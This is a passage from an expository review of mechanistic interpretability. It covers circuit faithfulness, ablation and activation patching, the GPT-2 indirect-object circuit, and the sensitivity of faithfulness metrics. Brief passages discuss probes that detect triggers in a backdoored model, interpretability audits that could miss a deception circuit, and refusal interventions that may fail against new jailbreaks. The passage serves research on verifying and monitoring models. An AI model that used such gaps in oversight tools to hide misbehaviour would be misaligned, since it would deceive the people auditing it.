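# Faithfulness of mechanistic interpretability: testing explanations by intervention, and how the tests fail under distribution shift

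## What a mechanistic explanation claims about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the parts and computations inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, which come without a description of what they compute. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the work to turning a complicated binary file back into readable source code.

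A mechanistic explanation claims that certain parts of a network, connected in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals and establishes cause and effect among them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adds that a valid explanation must refer to real entities within the model and make falsifiable predictions. Researchers usually test an explanation by changing the parts it names and observing the output.

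### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to each), takes a weighted mix of what their vectors contain, and adds the result to the vector at its own position. An MLP block works on each position separately, passing the vector through a nonlinear function and adding the result. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per token in the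 vocabulary, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token. If we leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and each attention term is itself a sum over that layer's heads.

A component in layer 9 receives the sum of everything that earlier components added to the stream, so a researcher can split its input into separate contributions and study what each one does. Information also stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly. A researcher can therefore draw the network as a directed graph, with a node for every component and an arrow from each component to every later one that receives its output. A component's activations are the numbers it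 produces on a particular input.

A circuit is a subset of this graph's components and connections that researchers think produces a behaviour. Researchers who propose a circuit also claim that the rest of the network matters little for that behaviour. They choose the size of the nodes, which can be whole attention heads, single neurons, or directions in activation space.

### Indirect object identification

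The field's most studied circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

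Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because a correct completion there has to score higher than every other word, not just the other name.

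Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation that consists of an algorithm and the attention heads that implement it. The algorithm finds all the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. In the network, this starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name has occurred before. Previous token heads and induction heads together supply much the same signal by another route. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) receive this signal, and their output lowers the attention that name mover heads pay to either "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers computed what each name mover would output if it attended to one name alone. That name was among the top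 five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two more groups of heads fit this explanation less well. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the right answer. Backup name mover heads do not normally move the name to the output, but they take over when the name movers are disabled, so disabling all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in these seven classes. It leaves the MLP blocks running as usual and does not explain them, although the model cannot do the task at all without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

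### Faithful and plausible explanations

The three-step algorithm is easy to believe before any test because it is roughly how a person would solve the puzzle. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier research had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrives at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For instance, a text generator trained on human-written justifications and attached to a model will produce convincing prose with no guaranteed connection to the model's computation.

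Jacovi and Goldberg considered a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would trust the model based on a false account of how it reached its prediction.

They also argued that people's judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had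 nothing to do with what the model relied on.

Agreement between the explanation's predictions and the model's outputs is better evidence, but it does not establish how the model computes those outputs. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run very different computations, one using robust features and the other using brittle shortcuts. Similarly, in IOI, the rules "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on every prompt from the 15 templates, so correct completions of those prompts cannot show which rule, if either, the network follows.

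Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means its predictions will differ from the model's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, and in which region of the input space, rather than whether it is faithful. This seems right, and it implies that a claim of faithfulness is incomplete until it specifies the inputs, which researchers easily forget once a circuit has a name and a diagram.

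### What a probe can and cannot establish

Researchers often study a network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations at one layer. If a probe could recover the repeated name from the residual stream at the last word of an IOI prompt, that would show that the information is present there, but not that any later component uses it.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which a high probe score can mislead. The probe may have picked up a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused downstream. And a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by fitting noise. Hewitt and Liang devised a control for this last problem in 2019. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the original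 probe. This control detects probes that are too flexible, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the information.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. Suppose that activations at some layer accurately predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to set the activations to a different value and see whether the model's refusals change.

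Probes are still useful when the only aim is detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in its prompt. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. That may be enough for a safety filter, but explaining how the trigger works requires an intervention.

### Ablation and activation patching

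Nearly every intervention has the same outline. Run the network on an input $x$, overwrite the activations of some set of components $S$ with replacement values $\tilde{h}_S$, let the remaining computation proceed, and compare the output with that of the untouched run:

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network and $M$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A large $s_S(x)$ means that the behaviour depended on the information in the overwritten activations.

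Ablation is an intervention that aims to remove the information a component carries. Zero ablation does this by setting the component's output to zeros. It is simple, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They suspected that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a baseline, which zero ablation also removes.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. For example, averaging a name mover head's output over many sentences with different names removes "Mary" but keeps the information that the head outputs a name. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". If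 they had averaged over IOI prompts, in which a name always repeats, the average would have preserved the information that some name is a duplicate, which the network needs for the task.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input, and researchers repeat this over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that averaging the effects of these individual replacements differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average activation. Suppose a component outputs +2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half, and the next component responds only to the size of that number. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the second component never receives in normal operation. Resampling inserts +2 or −2, so the second component's response doesn't change.

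Ablation results can depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists these among the decisions that papers often leave implicit. A proposed circuit's faithfulness score is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, which is a narrower use of "faithfulness" than Jacovi and Goldberg's.

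Activation patching uses a more specific replacement, an activation copied from another run of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the second prompt and saves the activations. They then run the first prompt, overwrite one MLP block's output with the saved one, and check whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every block maps where the difference between the two landmarks affects the answer. The map will not show components that handle what the prompts have in common, such as being in English and concerning a location.

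With well-chosen prompts, patching can answer questions that a probe cannot. Wang and colleagues tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name, such as "John", or the position of its first occurrence. When they copied these heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they copied from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the drop was less than 8% of that size. So this step relies on the position rather than the name, even if a probe could read the name there too.

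### A shift of inputs and a shift of internal states

A test of this kind uses a particular input distribution, meaning a set of prompts and their frequencies, and an explanation that holds on that distribution may fail on other prompts. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the IOI prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers had used their knowledge of the circuit to design the attack, so its success is evidence for the circuit. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the prompts used in the original analysis, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not fully understand the mechanism on these inputs.

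The other shift is in the network's activation distribution, and it can happen even when the prompts stay the same. This is the distribution of internal states that the network has on ordinary inputs, with no intervention. An intervention may combine one head's output from the Louvre run with everything else from the Colosseum run, and there may be no prompt that produces this combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common methods often create such off-distribution states, and they cite patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Researchers treat the results as evidence about the mechanism that the network uses naturally. This assumes that the intervention produces a state "the model could plausibly be in", as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) puts it.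 If it doesn't, the output may change as the explanation predicts, but through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

The two problems need different remedies. Testing on more varied prompts helps with a shift in inputs, but it does little about artificial internal states, because the same intervention can create them on every new prompt. Keeping the internal states realistic does not ensure that the explanation holds on untested prompts.

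Both are practical worries for someone who has to decide whether a deployed model is safe. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after analysing 30% of the model's computation, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. They also warn that these tools fail silently. For example, a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, raises no error when it stops working on unfamiliar inputs. According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention that changes refusal supports the claim that it does so under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals.

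## How faithfulness is scored by ablation and patching

To calculate a circuit's faithfulness score, researchers have to fix what counts as none of the behaviour and what counts as all of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues did this with a formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues adopted it for *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

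$M$ now stands for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, and $m$ for a measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. $m(M)$ is the value for the untouched model, $m(C)$ is the value when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when they ablate every component, leaving an empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model on average, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ ensures that a circuit gets no credit for behaviour that would survive without any of the components.

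### One circuit, two baselines

Suppose a model has to choose between "are" and "is", and $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Only two heads affect $m$. Head A adds 3 when the subject is plural and subtracts 3 when it is singular. Head B adds 1 whatever the subject is. On plural prompts, the full model $M$ therefore has $m(M) = 3 + 1 = 4$. A researcher proposes that head A alone is the circuit.

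Zero ablation removes head B's contribution. Mean ablation replaces each head's output with its average over a reference set, here half singular and half plural prompts. That average is 0 for head A and 1 for head B, so mean-ablating head B changes nothing.

| Ablation | $m(C)$ | $m(\varnothing)$ | $m(M)$ | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3/3 = 1 |

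The circuit, prompts and measure are the same in both rows. The right choice depends on whether the general preference for "are" counts as part of the behaviour, which can't be determined from the formula.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a real case of this. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs each token's position, which it gets through one particular connection. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves that information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. But zero ablation erases the information and breaks the model, so the connection has to be in the circuit.

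Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and one other. The algorithms all used or approximated resample ablation, but they were scored against the circuits that zero ablation requires, and none fully recovered them. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and changed the target to the circuits that resample ablation requires, and all three algorithms then recovered them perfectly.

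### Scores above 1 and below 0

The score has no upper or lower limit, even though it looks like a percentage. A third head in the example, head N, could subtract 1 when the subject is plural and add 1 when it is singular. It would work against the right answer, as the negative name mover heads do in the IOI circuit. The full model would then have $m(M) = 3 + 1 - 1 = 3$. Under mean ablation, the circuit with only head A would still have $m(C) = 4$, because the ablation removes the 1 that head N subtracts. Its score would be $(4-1)/(3-1) = 1.5$. A circuit with only head N would have $m(C) = 0$ and a score of $(0-1)/(3-1) = -0.5$, which is negative because the model does worse with this circuit than with everything ablated.

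*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores for circuits in Pythia-70m, a small language model, that were "either much lower or much higher than 1.0". Adding more features to the circuits moved the scores toward 1, but slowly and with reversals. Because adding a component that takes part in the computation can move the score either way, a circuit that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily closer to the model's mechanism than one that scores 0.7.

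*MIB* deals with this by scoring a method over circuits of every size. A method ranks the network's connections by importance, and $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit that contains the top proportion $k$ of them. The benchmark then computes two areas from the curve of faithfulness scores $f(\mathcal{C}_k)$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right| dk$$

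A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. A circuit with a faithfulness score of 1.5 therefore raises CPR, but for CMD it is as bad as one with a score of 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model do well at a task, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

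*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly detects strong negative components will add them to its circuits early, which lowers $f$ and makes CMD worse. The objection seems fair for the smallest circuits on the curve. In the example above, a method that picked out head N first would get a worse CMD, although head N affects the answer and belongs in any full account.

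### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else, and a faithfulness score near 1 is evidence of sufficiency. The circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate only the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure necessity using the same formula with the circuit's complement (everything outside it) in place of $C$. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

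Arora and colleagues call the second measure completeness, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also treats necessity and completeness as the same thing. But Wang and colleagues, who introduced completeness as a criterion for circuits, had asked for more. Write $F$ for the average logit difference and $C \setminus K$ for the circuit with the components in $K$ ablated as well. Their criterion is that

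$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should stay alike however one damages them. They also defined minimality, which requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other circuit components such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

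$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

Logic gates show how one of these properties can hold without another. Suppose each component carries a 1 in normal operation and a 0 when ablated, and the behaviour occurs when the gate's output is 1.

| What the model computes | Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A | no | yes | no | no |
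| A OR B | A | yes | no | no | yes |
| (A OR B) AND D | A, D | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A AND B, with E idle | A, B, E | yes | yes | yes | no |

With the AND gate, ablating A stops the behaviour, but A cannot produce it without B. With the OR gate, A can produce the behaviour alone, but ablating A has no effect because B still produces it. A researcher who checked only the faithfulness score would accept A as the whole explanation of the OR gate and miss B.

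The third row is the most worrying in practice. The circuit of A and D works alone, the model fails without it, and neither part is dispensable, yet the circuit omits B. Only the full completeness test detects the omission. If we set $K$ to A, the circuit without A fails, while the model without A still works through B.

Completeness in this strict sense implies both sufficiency (take $K$ to be empty) and necessity (take $K$ to be the whole circuit). Nobody can check it fully for a circuit of realistic size, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), note that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness score, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

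The same gates also complicate the search for a circuit when researchers patch one component at a time. Patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but has a different answer. In noising, researchers run the clean prompt and insert activations from the corrupted one, to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert clean activations, to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising either input of an AND gate changes the output, while denoising only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. For an OR gate, denoising either input restores the output, while noising only one does nothing.

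They also give an example in which denoising could lead someone to overlook a necessary component. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the representations of both words are all necessary.

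Backup heads behave like the second input of an imperfect OR gate. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, *The Hydra Effect* found that backup components restore about 70% of what an ablated component contributed. A noising experiment can usually still detect the original component from the remaining 30%, but it greatly underestimates the component's importance.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned these observations into a method. They add a third gate, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. They prove that noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, and that denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. Most circuit-finding methods use only noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. When both are run, connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that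 only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally sensitive, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all needed.

Chen and colleagues also worked out that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest necessary circuit contains every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. So a search for the smallest circuit with a high faithfulness score will discard backup mechanisms, even when the search works as intended.

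### The IOI circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit on all three of their criteria in 2022. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. They calculated this by dividing $m(C)$ by $m(M)$ without subtracting $m(\varnothing)$. For minimality, they found that every component had some set $K$ for which removing the component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original, a low threshold.

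The completeness results were worse. The circuit and the model stayed close when the researchers chose $K$ at random or removed one whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging $K$, adding one component at a time, they found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

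They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name mover heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they proposed, so it would have been the better choice on faithfulness alone. Random knockouts showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working through heads that the simpler circuit left out.

Two years later, Miller and colleagues showed how much the 87% depended on the details of the test. They listed six choices a researcher has to make, including whether to ablate components or connections, what values to insert, and at which token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices.

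Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes only what one component receives. Ablating connections matches the original claim better, and it also removes more of the network, because it cuts any connection between circuit heads that isn't part of the explanation. Miller and colleagues found that scores were substantially higher with this method, even though it removes more. When they kept to the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. Presumably some of the removed connections had been pushing the model's output away from the right answer.

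Several other changes also moved the score:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically clear when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated connections.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specification, lowered the score.
- A larger reference set for the mean raised it.
- Prompts in which the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") scored differently from prompts in which it comes second.

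The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 87.5% and 500%, which average to 294%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without those, scores varied so widely that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This seems to me the most damaging of their results, because an explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task should hold for most individual prompts.

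*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation despite the sensitivity to ablation values, arguing that inserting unusual values should hurt performance much more often than it helps. If so, mean ablation will tend to underrate a circuit, and a high score can be trusted. The paper also reports that ablating the parts claimed to be relevant destroyed performance. But it acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that resamples every activation the explanation treats as irrelevant. Even if unusual values rarely help, ablation can still improve a circuit's performance by removing components that oppose it, such as head N above.

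*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found something like this in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Heads selected by one method gave high accuracy on several languages when the researchers zero-ablated all the others, but ablating the selected heads did much less damage than ablating those selected by a rival method. The researchers suggest that the other heads may be redundant with the selected ones or may interfere with them. Only interference would make a high faithfulness score misleading.

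Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) cite Miller and colleagues' work as showing that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. The higher-scoring circuit may then be the worse one. In response, they built software, described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, that reports six diagnostics for each circuit instead of one score.

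### The score as an average over inputs and interventions

A faithfulness score is therefore relative to a metric, an input distribution, and an intervention distribution, which is the rule that decides which components to change and what values to give them. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes all three explicit by writing the score as an expected value:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[\,Y(X,I)\,\big]$$

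The input $X$ is drawn from the input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the intervention $I$ is drawn from the intervention distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported score is an estimate of $\theta$ from a finite number of tests, and changing $\mathcal{D}$, $\Pi$ or $Y$ changes $\theta$.

The choice of $\Pi$ can have a large effect on the score. Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits and made a smaller version by reducing one layer from 512 units to the 256 whose activations varied most. In each test, every kept unit had a probability $p$ of receiving its value from a different image, in both networks, and the score was the proportion of tests in which the original and smaller networks gave the same answer. The score was 0.99 with $p = 0.1$ and 0.69 with $p = 0.5$, so reporting only the first figure would make the simplification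 look almost perfect.

The choice of metric mattered only under the harsher interventions. For $p$ up to 0.2, three metrics gave statistically indistinguishable scores between 0.94 and 0.99. For $p = 0.5$, counting matching answers gave 0.67, while comparing the networks' full output probabilities gave 0.58.

Asiaee's other contribution is a way to attach error bars. If a researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true value within

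$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which invalidates such an interval. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test and guarantee, with 95% probability, that all of them contain the true value at once. A researcher can then stop at any point. One kind of sequence, called a betting sequence, also narrows faster when the results vary little.

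Researchers who look for failures have a similar problem, because they test the most suspicious interventions more often than sampling from $\Pi$ would. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by $\Pi(I)/q(I)$, where $q(I)$ is the probability that they chose that intervention, so the weighted average still estimates the average under $\Pi$.

For IOI, Asiaee measured how much of the clean behaviour returns when the researcher runs a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's heads to their clean activations:

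$$\Delta = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_\text{patch} - g_\text{corr}}{g_\text{clean} - g_\text{corr}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the logit difference in the patched, corrupted and clean runs, and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the clean behaviour. With a betting sequence, 357 tests were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.95. With the more conservative sequence, based on Hoeffding's inequality, 2,000 tests were not enough.

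These figures are precise, but they should not replace the 87%. This is a denoising test, and the smallest circuit, which has only the three name mover heads, recovered 0.964. Their clean activations already contain the result of the earlier duplicate detection and inhibition, just as the neuron's activation does in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, so the other heads have little to add. Clipping also hides some of the spread that Miller and colleagues found. A circuit with unclipped values of 1.5 and 0.5 on two prompts averages 1, or 0.75 after clipping, and neither average shows how far the circuit was from the model on each prompt. Asiaee acknowledges that the intervals concern only the estimate, not whether the chosen metric captures the mechanism.

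### Necessity without specificity

Removing the first MLP block from GPT-2 small ruins its performance on IOI, but would probably ruin its performance on almost any other task too. We may therefore learn little about a task from a circuit that passes a necessity test. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific, meaning that ablating a task's circuit hurts performance on that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

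They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice colour copying, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They found circuits with two attribution methods, which estimate the effect of patching each component without patching each one separately. EAP-IG, the method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the metric, averaged over points between the two inputs. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues found that RelP was the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark.

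For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the 10% of components with the highest attribution. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then zero-ablated it and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Since removing any large set of components does some damage, they compared the result with that of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

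$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing ablated})}$$

Most circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks passed this test, and the main exception was Boolean logic. The circuits were also consistent across prompts. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit typically covered 89% of the circuit for an individual prompt.

They measured specificity as the drop in accuracy on a task when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task when they ablated each of the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, this gap was 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP. Ablating the circuit for addition, say, would hurt a model's answers to science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same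 conclusions.

Comparisons with random components can't reveal this. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits outscored 100 same-sized random sets of connections. This comparison is useful, but a set of general-purpose components could also beat random sets on every task.

The picture was very different when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

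| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Neuron-level circuits are specific to their tasks, but they barely recur across prompts, so they describe only a small part of what happens on any one prompt. IOI was an exception even at the neuron level, since ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. Preliminary results for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network identifies, were similar to those for neurons.

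The two attribution methods also identified different components as important. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The choice of method thus appears to affect a circuit's contents more than the choice of task does.

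Part of the reason is that EAP-IG favours MLP blocks. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in two versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each version has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks and the rest are heads. A circuit with 10% of the components has about 23, so circuits that consist almost entirely of MLP blocks can hardly avoid sharing most of them. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the six tasks' circuits had 17 components in common, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

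A circuit with low specificity can still be correct, because a model may well use the same components for many tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help it generalise. Merullo and colleagues had earlier found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit reappear in its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and they took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. That may be true for two tasks so similar, but addition and science questions share components too, and it is hard to see what algorithm they would have in common. Low specificity is still a practical problem for anyone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by ablating its circuit, since ablating heads and MLP blocks might remove the behaviour along with much of what the model does well.

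## Matching a network to an algorithm by interchange interventions

A high faithfulness score is evidence that a network needs little beyond certain components for a task, but it doesn't show what those components compute. The network implements a particular algorithm only if each intermediate value in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part affects the output just as changing the value would affect the algorithm's answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the search for such a match "what-then-where", because researchers first choose a candidate algorithm and then look for its variables in the network's activations.

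Causal abstraction is the theory that makes the claim precise. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, meaning sets of variables that depend on one another and that a researcher can also set by hand. Write $N_i(x)$ for the state of the network on input $x$ after an intervention $i$, and use $A$ for the algorithm in the same way. Two maps connect the models. The map $\tau$ turns a network state into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

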